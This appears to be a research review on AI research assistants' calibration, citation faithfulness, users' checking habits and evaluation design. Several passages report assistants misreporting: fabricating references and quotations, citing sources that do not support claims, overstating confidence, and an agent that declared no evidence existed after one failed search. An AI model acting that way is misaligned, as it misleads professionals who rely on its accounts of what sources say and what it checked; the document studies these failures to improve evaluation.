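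It is easy to overstate what a failed search shows. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) distinguishes "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that had to find mutations in a particular gene linked to protein deposits in the brain. The first page of results contained no direct match, so the agent concluded that there was no evidence and stopped. Reuters discourages "it was not known" for a similar reason. When a search fails, an assistant should say what it searched for and where.

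The model's own uncertainty is the hardest kind to establish. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to estimate it. Developers can use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. None of these methods checks the claim against a source. A model may give a high probability to a false claim because the claim appeared often in its training data.

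### What calibration measures

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be true. Suppose an assistant makes ten claims about Eastmere, each with 90 percent confidence, and seven are true. Its calibration gap is its average confidence minus its accuracy:

0.90 − 7/10 = 0.20.

The assistant was over-confident by 20 percentage points on these ten claims, but ten are too few to be sure that it is over-confident in general. If errors occur independently, an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7 percent of the time.

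Researchers often also report the Brier score, which measures how far each stated confidence was from the outcome. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Here it is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25.

The following table compares this assistant with two others that make the same ten claims.

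| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | Claims to check to find all three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent for every claim | 20 points | 0.25 | All ten |
| 70 percent for every claim | None | 0.21 | All ten |
| 100 percent for five claims, all true; 40 percent for the other five, two of them true | None | 0.12 | Five |

If seven of an assistant's ten claims are true and it states 70 percent confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which three are false. A single confidence score for a whole report has the same problem, even if it is accurate on average. A professional needs the assistant to state lower confidence in the claims that are more likely to be false.

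### Do assistants express doubt in the right places?

The EBU's 2025 study of news answers found significant issues in nearly half of them. Its chapter on over-confidence reports that the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's earlier test. The EBU also cites the media-rating company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later.

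Most of the EBU's questions had answers, so a low refusal rate is not a fault in itself. The journalists were more concerned that the assistants' answers rarely expressed doubt. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when a good journalist would have written "we don't know". When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and added, "You might be confusing this with a sci-fi movie". Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days.

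Researchers at OpenAI, whom the EBU quotes, think models guess because training and testing reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance only when *p* is above 50 percent.

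According to CJR, research by the Tow Center found that AI answers may sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right, and Hagar's group observed much the same. A user who relies on the tone will spend time checking correct claims and let wrong ones through. The CJR article gives no figures for how often this happens.

Full Fact tests chatbots daily and scores whether their answers communicate uncertainty and acknowledge their limits. It also found missing caveats. On subjects where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, for example, several chatbots gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

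Newer models are much better at declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 out of 100.

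The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which include refusals and partial answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50 percent, although it gave wrong answers to only 20 percent of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

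The model that answers the most questions correctly may also give more false answers than another model. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68 percent, but its overall score is 46. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 gets about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. A journalist might reasonably prefer Carbon, which leaves more questions unanswered but gives fewer false answers.

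Companies' own figures may be very different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and showed 2 percent about three hours later. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of performance. The 2 percent and the 51 percent from Artificial Analysis come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but readers need to know how each rate is defined to interpret it.

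Declining to answer is a crude way to signal uncertainty, but fewer studies test whether models' stated confidence is accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always improve on older ones.

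Results on open-ended work are less encouraging. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of proving or disproving. It estimated its chance of success at 62 percent on average, but proved or disproved about 10 percent of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50 percent every time. The selection probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates as likely successes will pick many that it has overrated. Predicting success on a research problem also differs from judging a claim one has just written.

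None of these tests covers cited answers. They measure what a model remembers, how it answers multiple-choice questions or how well it predicts its own success, whereas a research assistant also has to judge the pages it finds. *DualStake* (2026) notes that the calibration of deep research agents has received relatively little attention. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) proposes a system that splits a report into smaller questions and attaches a confidence level to each claim. This would help the user choose what to check, but the user couldn't tell from a number alone whether low confidence came from conflicting sources, a weak source or a failed search.

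Agents may also fail to mention that the question was unclear. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave three deep research agents questions with important details missing. It warns that such agents may answer a broader or different question with good citations, usually without telling the user that anything was missing. Such an answer could be useless even if every citation in it were faithful.

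### What users do when an assistant sounds unsure

In a 2025 pilot, Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*) tested whether people check a chatbot's sources more often when it says it is unsure. Six participants answered obscure quiz questions with the chatbot's help. Half of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and half cited an unrelated page. Participants opened 70 percent of the citations when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30 percent when it didn't. After opening a source, they accepted 58 percent of the answers with a matching citation and 16 percent of those with an unrelated one.

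A newsroom would hope for this result, but six people are far too few to establish it. Sohn and colleagues also report that doubt reduced acceptance more when the citation was unrelated, by 10 percentage points compared with about 7. With 60 answers in each group, that is a difference of two answers. The published percentages imply that participants accepted nearly all the unchecked answers with unrelated citations, but only about 62 percent of the unchecked answers with matching ones. This is odd, because they should not have been able to tell the two apart without opening the source.

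A larger experiment found that showing uncertainty can reduce checking. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people without medical jobs answer eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

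People who saw the diagram opened the supplied links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often (25 percent compared with 34). One participant said they hadn't verified an answer because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The shading did not significantly change how often people checked, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups, with no significant differences.

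Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without outside sources. A bare "I'm not sure" gives people nothing to inspect, which may be why it sent Sohn's participants to the citation. This comparison is tentative because the questions and displays differed. Each level of detail also came with its own way of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Villavicencio and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect.

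The largest study found that confidence signals hardly changed how accurate people thought an answer was. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed just as little, even though the wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. Participants could not check anything during the task, so the study measured their impressions, not their behavior.

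Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason for the small effect. Some took "85 percent confident" to mean that the answer had an 85 percent chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85 percent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 percent of it came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who interprets high confidence this way will probably check less.

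None of these experiments tested professionals working on something they would publish. A reporter who expects an editor's questions may respond to an uncertainty flag more carefully than someone answering a quiz.

### Do people ignore constant hedging?

A common objection to flagging uncertainty is that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway.

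Developers have some incentive to make assistants hedge too much. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people lost more trust when a chatbot had sounded confident and was wrong, and one interviewee said he would probably stop using AI if that happened. The researchers suggest that cautious signals may therefore be preferable. Caution is sensible for a single answer, but an assistant that hedges every claim protects its developer's reputation without making the user better informed.

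Assistants could flag fewer claims and give a reason for each flag. The interviewees asked for something similar. They wanted to know what a confidence score was based on, and one suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold with a request to fact-check them. Unlike a percentage, a flag such as "the evaluation and the news report give different figures" also shows the user which two documents to compare.

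There is little experimental support for this reply. One version of Warren and colleagues' chatbot showed its sources and gave a reason in words, such as that few sources listed the same instructions. People rated it highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, but the lowest-rated version scored 3.34. In a study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. A professional can catch a false alarm by opening the source, though this takes time.

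A greater danger is that users will treat every unflagged claim as verified. Citations add to this risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews research which found that citations can increase trust even when they offer weak support. An assistant can reduce the risk by stating what it checked. For example, it could say that it compared every figure with the transport authority's evaluation, but took the director's quotation from a news report and did not see the original speech.

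## Do users check less once they rely on an assistant?

An assistant that states what it checked still leaves some checks to the user. The common fear that AI makes people stop checking combines three claims, each of which needs a different kind of study: people check little, the same people check less the longer they use an assistant, and people lose the ability to check.

| Claim | A study that could establish it | What often weakens such studies |
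|---|---|---|
| People check little | Records of which sources users open while they work | Nobody recorded people without an assistant, who may check just as little |
| The same people check less over time | Records of the same users over weeks or months, with the assistant's error rate held steady | The study is too short for a habit to form |
| People lose the skill | Tests without the assistant before and after a period of use, and the same tests for people who never used it | There is no such comparison group, so tiredness or harder questions could explain a decline |

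The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

### How often do people open the links?

The Pew Research Center analyzed how 900 adults in the United States browsed the web in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Most people who search Google are not verifying anything. Summaries also appear more often for some kinds of question than for others, so they may not account for the whole difference.

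In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question mid-2025 versions of nine assistants and judge whether the answers were accurate. This gave the students a reason to check the references, though nobody told them to. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22 percent and a click rate of about 12 percent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even when they used Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy.

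A click rate of 12 percent may be less alarming than it sounds. ChatGPT gave between nine and ten references per answer, so if the rate is a share of the references shown, the students opened about one per answer. They also had little reason to doubt the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. The study had too few students, twelve, to rank the nine systems.

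People also use citations without opening them. CJR reports that Nick Hagar's group interviewed 20 people who use AI to find news. The interviewees scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Some described this as a "transitive property", meaning that they trusted CNN and so could trust an answer that cited it. But the assistant may have misreported CNN's article. The interviewees said they still went to established outlets for high-stakes stories. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Li and Aral, in which links raised Americans' trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

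### Who checks, and which answers?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded which web pages 199 people visited while they answered six factual multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer that included links, and people could also click a button to open a Google search. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. But Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after people had answered the questions, so some may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot in an error.

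People were not measurably more or less likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. They checked somewhat more when they thought a question was difficult for a chatbot, but this did not direct their checks toward the wrong answers. A user who checks only what looks doubtful will therefore probably miss many errors.

Those who did check hardly ever used the chatbot's citations. Only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Fact-checkers also look for independent confirmation, and a separate search can test whether a claim is true. But that search can't show whether the cited source supports the sentence, which a professional needs to know before reusing the citation.

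Consulting another AI tool made people's answers measurably more accurate, but visiting more ordinary websites did not. This doesn't mean that reading sources is useless, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. The benefit of a second AI tool was statistically clear only when the first chatbot was already right.

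The participants may have checked more than they would have at home, because they knew the software was recording their browsing and the search button reminded them that they could check.

### Does looking at the evidence catch the error?

A user can look at the evidence and still miss a mistake. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had introduced errors into about 30 percent of the details. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw another AI's explanation of whether the detail was correct.

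| Evidence shown | Time per judgment | Details accepted | Overall accuracy | Errors caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5 percent | 85.7 percent | 74 percent |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7 percent | 83.1 percent | 81 percent |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5 percent | 80.8 percent | 40 percent |

The last column is a calculation from the published averages. Accuracy counts the correct details that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts the correct details they accepted and the wrong ones they accepted. If *d* is the share of wrong details that people rejected, then

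accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*).

For the AI explanation, this gives 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so *d* is about 0.40.

People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the other groups, though they were equally confident. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different because they also accepted nearly all the correct details. Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as errors become rarer. If only 5 percent of the details had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with the AI explanation would have had the highest accuracy, at 95 percent compared with 90 percent for the group with the full article, while missing three of every five errors.

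Irons and colleagues explain the result with earlier research on automation. A tool that gathers information usually helps people, but one that also recommends a decision can make them less engaged and less likely to notice its mistakes. The researchers asked the second AI to justify each detail, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one. An explanation that presented the evidence without a verdict might do less harm.

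Passages were a good compromise for simple details, such as where a study was done. For lists and summaries, which drew on several parts of an article, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They also scored higher than those with the passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. A professional checking a broad conclusion should therefore read more than the highlighted excerpt.

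### Why are rare errors easier to miss?

People who supervise a system that usually works tend to watch it less closely. Psychologists call this automation complacency, a term from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. Complacent users of a research assistant would open fewer sources or read them less carefully.

Checking a more reliable assistant less often is partly sensible, because errors take longer to find. If it takes three minutes to open a source and compare it with a claim, a user finds an error every 30 minutes on average when one citation in ten is bad, and every five hours when one in 100 is bad. But experience also misleads users about rare errors, because most users won't see one in a small number of checks. A user who checks 20 citations has an 82 percent chance of finding nothing wrong when the error rate is 1 percent, compared with 12 percent when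 it is 10 percent.

People also miss things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for target objects, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Comparing a sentence with its source is a different task, but someone who has found 50 good citations in a row may likewise expect the next one to be good and read it less carefully.

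Møller and colleagues tested what happens when a reliable assistant starts to fail. They gave 917 people three rounds of questions about YouTube videos of up to five minutes. For one group, an AI assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. In that round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video answered only about 20 percent of the questions correctly. Those who had watched it did only 5 to 9 percentage points worse than people without an assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

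Skipping a video a few minutes long was enough to make most people repeat a false answer without feeling any less sure of it. But they may have trusted the assistant from the beginning, rather than becoming complacent after two good rounds. The experiment can't show which, because no group had an assistant that was wrong from the start.

A better assistant can improve the finished work even if users become complacent, but it does not always do so. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 citations are bad, and the user checks half of the 100 and catches every error among them. On average, five bad citations remain. If a new version has only two bad citations and the user checks a tenth, about 1.8 remain on average, so the work improves even though each error is more likely to get through. But if the new version has six bad citations and the user stops checking, all six remain and the work gets worse.

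### Do the same people check less over time?

If complacency builds with experience, we would expect people to check less as they receive more good answers. Evidence for this is limited. Yazan and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited ordinary websites between the first question and the sixth, but sessions averaged only about 20 minutes, which leaves little time for a habit to form.

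In the last round of the video experiment, people with the deceptive assistant answered 45 percent of questions about short videos, and 60 percent of those about longer ones, without having watched the relevant part. Møller and colleagues also give more general figures of about 30 and 40 percent. The higher figures for the last round could mean that people had begun to skip the videos, but the two sets of figures cover different rounds and partly different people.

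*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) describes a researcher who became less careful within a single session. She was using ChatGPT to summarize a paper and looked up one quotation because it had given her inaccurate ones before. She found the words, concluded that the quotation was correct, and did not check the next two. But the two parts of the quotation she checked came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. It might have failed as a quotation under a newsroom's rules, so perhaps she should have been worried by what she found.

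Researchers could test for complacency by giving some people an assistant that makes many errors and others one that makes few, and recording which sources they open over several weeks. Both groups would then receive the same planted errors. If the people with the better assistant missed more of these errors, its earlier reliability would be the likely cause.

### Do people lose the skill of checking?

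*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 adults in the United States and Britain for four weeks. The researchers, at MIT's Media Lab, recruited the participants online and tested them at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

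The chatbot improved participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But when they judged new items alone afterward, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than in the first session. The decline came almost entirely from fake items that they mistook for real ones.

That result may not reflect a lasting loss of skill, which should also have lowered accuracy at the start of the later sessions, before anyone had used the chatbot that day. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in the fourth week, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came at least partly from tiredness or short-term dependence right after using the chatbot. They had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so people might also have tired of the exercise itself.

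The study provides some evidence that four weeks of help didn't teach people to manage without it, although many thought it had. Eighteen of the 67 participants went from skeptical to confident that they were learning from the AI. Another noticed the opposite by the last session, writing that the chatbot had compared the sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

The conversations are mixed evidence of how critical people remained. By a keyword count, their agreement with the chatbot rose from about 21 to 28.5 percent, but they also questioned it slightly more at the end than at the beginning. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so it was unusually reliable, and agreeing with it more often was usually the right decision.

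Spotting a fake news picture and comparing a claim with its source are different skills. A journalist who stops opening sources may still know how to check a claim against one. The journalist is probably more at risk of losing the subject knowledge needed to notice an odd claim, since people acquire that knowledge partly by reading sources. Rani and colleagues mention a study closer to professional work, in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool to detect it.

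### Do professionals check more carefully?

There are good reasons to expect professionals to check more than the public. An error can damage their reputation, they know what a sound source looks like, and someone may review their work. But they also have deadlines and far more citations to check than someone answering six quiz questions.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 16 academic researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, use an assistant for half an hour on work they had already planned. The researchers did not know at first that the study was about checking. Many checked in ways the public seldom does, by opening papers, searching for authors' publication records and rejecting blogs. A doctoral student in law said of information he intended to use in his work, "I go for the verification".

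Yet their checks had predictable gaps. They most often checked when a claim clashed with what they already knew. Several of those who asked for a summary of an unfamiliar paper simply accepted it, although they were the least able to notice a mistake. Six of the 16 put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their work. This saves time on ideas they will never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never get around to checking. Even if they do, the claim may already have shaped what they read next.

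Six participants noticed inaccuracies but accepted them. One saw that the assistant had written "GPT-4" where the paper studied GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and decided the two were equivalent. Accepting this may have been reasonable for private notes, but the wording would be an error in a published paper. Others had trouble finding a claim in the source because the assistant had reworded it, so a text search found nothing.

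The participants were thinking aloud, which may have made them more careful. Thinking aloud also reveals mainly deliberate decisions, because someone who reads past a citation without considering whether to check it has nothing to report.

Alongside their audit of invented references, Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of these respondents, 41.5 percent said they copied reference entries in BibTeX, a common file format, without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3 percent said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 41.3 percent said they came across invented references often or very often. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, however, 76.7 percent said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 percent said they had never suspected a fake one.

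Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence, so the true figures may be worse. But the survey measures how much researchers check, not whether AI changed it. Copying references was common long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite older research estimating that authors took a substantial share of their citations from other papers without consulting the original. They also found the same wrong title in 16 papers and traced it to the "cite" button on a website.

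Barnoy and Reich found that trust affected checking among Israeli reporters before AI assistants were in use. Court rulings and newspaper corrections identify lawyers and reporters who failed to check an assistant's output, but they can't show how often others check successfully, because a successful check usually leaves no public record.

The click rates of students and the public are therefore a poor guide to how many sources a professional opens. But the reasons people miss errors probably apply to professionals too. Long stretches without an error make checking seem unrewarding to anyone, and researchers also accepted plausible answers on unfamiliar subjects. It is less certain that an AI explanation would mislead professionals as easily. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators, who know their material and care about its quality, might resist such explanations better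 than the public did. That advantage should be smallest when professionals are new to a subject, as general reporters often are.

### How many invented references reach publication?

Fabricated references in published papers are those that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. Some of these references may have come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research, and the audit did not prove that AI invented each one.

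Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covered more fields by examining 111 million references in three collections of preprints and working papers and a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find anywhere, then subtracted the share from before AI models came into wide use, which mostly reflected obscure sources and formatting errors. Assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year, they estimated that the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025.

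Neither increase shows that individual authors have become less careful. The share of published references that are invented depends on how many references come from AI, how many of those are invented, and how many of the invented ones get past every check. Suppose 1 percent of references come from AI, a fifth of those are invented, and half of the invented ones get past every check. Then 0.1 percent of published references are invented. If the share from AI grows to 5 percent and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 0.5 percent, even though everyone checks as carefully as before.

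The audits do show that existing checks are inadequate. When Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints with their published journal versions, 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers contain only a few, so they are hard to find. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found 20 papers with nonexistent references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. In about two-thirds of the papers, their software flagged only one or two references as suspicious. A typical paper at these conferences has 39 references, so if one is fake, a reviewer who opens five at random has about a 13 percent chance of finding it.

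Software can check a whole reference list, but it raises many false alarms. When Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on 104 references, the most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. A person would still have had to look up the 68 flagged references.

None of these counts includes real papers that fail to support the sentences citing them.

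## How should assistants be evaluated for professional use?

Published errors depend on both the assistant and the person who checks its work, so an evaluation for professional use has to measure both. Newsrooms have already written down much of what to look for in an assistant's answers. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) turns the findings of the EBU and BBC's 2025 study of assistants' answers to news questions into a set of criteria.

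### The broadcasters' toolkit

According to the toolkit, a good answer is accurate, gives enough context, separates opinion from fact and shows where its information comes from. Yezza and colleagues list 38 ways an answer can fall short, with examples from the study. Fourteen of these concern sourcing, and they fall into five groups:

| Problem | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all, or none for a key claim | Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source |
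| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant, outdated, satirical, unreliable or partisan sources; too many or too few | Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was underway and cited a BBC page from 2006 |
| No support | The source does not contain or support the claim | ChatGPT gave precise figures on China's exports that were in neither of its two sources |
| Sources that are hard to check | Paywalls, other languages, home pages, invented links | Copilot supported an answer in English with a documentary in German |
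| Misleading attribution | Naming an outlet without linking to it, wrongly claiming it has no coverage, or crediting it with agency copy | Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies |

Quotations have their own category because misquoting someone can create legal liability and readers expect quoted words to be exact. The category covers invented, altered and misattributed quotations, as well as real quotations that appear without quotation marks.

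The toolkit lists faults but doesn't explain how to count or weigh them. In the study, journalists rated each whole answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion, so the results can't show how many individual citations were bad. Because each broadcaster put each question to each assistant only once, the results also can't show whether the same question would have produced the same fault the next day. The study did not test whether an assistant had drawn a claim from the page it cited, or how many errors a user would have caught.

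### Tests for the three duties

Faithful citation, provenance and flagged uncertainty, the three duties that follow from professional norms and the philosophy of testimony, each need their own tests.

| Duty | Test | Unit | Verifier | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful citation: existence | Open the link and compare the title, author and date | One citation | Software; a person reviews apparent failures | The source doesn't exist, or the reference misdescribes it |
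| Faithful citation: support | Compare the claim with the full source | One claim-citation pair | A model that people have tested on this assistant's citations | The source doesn't fully support the claim as worded |
| Faithful citation: quotations | Search the source for the quoted words | One quotation | Software for the wording; a person for the speaker and context | A changed word, the wrong speaker or a misleading cut |
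| Provenance | Compare the answer with the search log and follow the source back to the original | The path behind one claim | Software for the log; a person for the original | The assistant had not opened the page, did not name the original, or presented copies as independent |
| Flagged uncertainty | Ask questions whose sources contain known doubts, mixed with questions whose sources don't | One claim | An answer key that people have prepared | A missing flag, a needless flag or the wrong reason |

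A claim that needs a source and has none should also count as a failure. Otherwise a developer could improve an assistant's score by making it cite less. Evaluators should record partial support separately and correct the grading model's verdicts for its known error rates.

Since a search log can't show whether the assistant used a page it opened, an evaluator could also give the assistant a copy of the Eastmere evaluation with the 12 percent figure changed to 17 percent. If the assistant still writes 12 percent and cites the altered copy, the figure came from somewhere else.

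To test whether an assistant flags uncertainty when it should, the evaluator can prepare small sets of documents. One set might contain the Eastmere evaluation and a later correction, another only a summary of the evaluation, and a third nothing that answers the question. Questions with no known doubt are just as important, because without them an assistant that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

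An answer can pass all these tests and still mislead. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. Both numbers were in the source, but ChatGPT left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge. Yezza and colleagues classify this as missing context. A verifier that compares the claim with the source might well accept it, so someone who knows the subject should also read a sample of complete answers.

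### Weighting errors by consequence

A simple error rate counts a wrong date and an invented quotation as equally bad. Reliability engineers often weight failures by severity instead. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues do this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for AI agents that carry out tasks such as editing a database. They give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and score each task by its worst violation.

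An evaluator could apply the same weights to citation errors, with 0.25 for a wrong date in a background sentence, 0.5 for an unsupported claim and 1 for an invented quotation. Suppose one assistant gets eight such dates wrong per 100 citations, for an error score of 2. Another makes two unsupported claims and invents two quotations per 100 citations, for an error score of 3. The second assistant makes half as many errors but gets the worse score.

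Weighting doesn't fully solve the problem, because under these weights an assistant could offset an invented quotation by getting four more dates right, which no editor would accept. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. Evaluators should therefore report invented quotations and nonexistent sources separately and set a maximum rate for each.

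The weights also depend on how the professional will use the claim. A wrong date may hardly matter in a profile of a politician, but in a court brief it could determine whether the court finds that a lawsuit was filed on time. Evaluators should set the weights before they see the results, so that they can't choose weights that favor a particular assistant.

### Why one run is not enough

Trying each prompt only once can make an unreliable model look nearly perfect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions. On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right, but they were consistently right across repeated tries and related questions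 on only 85.8 percent of the families on average.

These percentages are weak evidence about citations. The models did not search the web, about three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. But the gap between the two scores is a good reason to repeat any test of an assistant meant for daily professional use.

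Research agents can vary much more than this. In April 2026, Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times (*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, 2026). For pairs of reports, they divided the number of web addresses the two shared by the number of different addresses in the two combined. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would have had about two in common. The reports overlapped somewhat more in the organizations, products and other named things they mentioned, with a median of 0.12.

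Two pages can support the same claim, so different sources are not necessarily worse. The study covered one agent and one prompt, and did not check whether the citations were faithful. But it shows that an evaluator who examines one report may learn little about the sources the next user will see.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a simple measure of consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which an assistant succeeds on a question, its consistency on that question is

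(2*p* − 1)².

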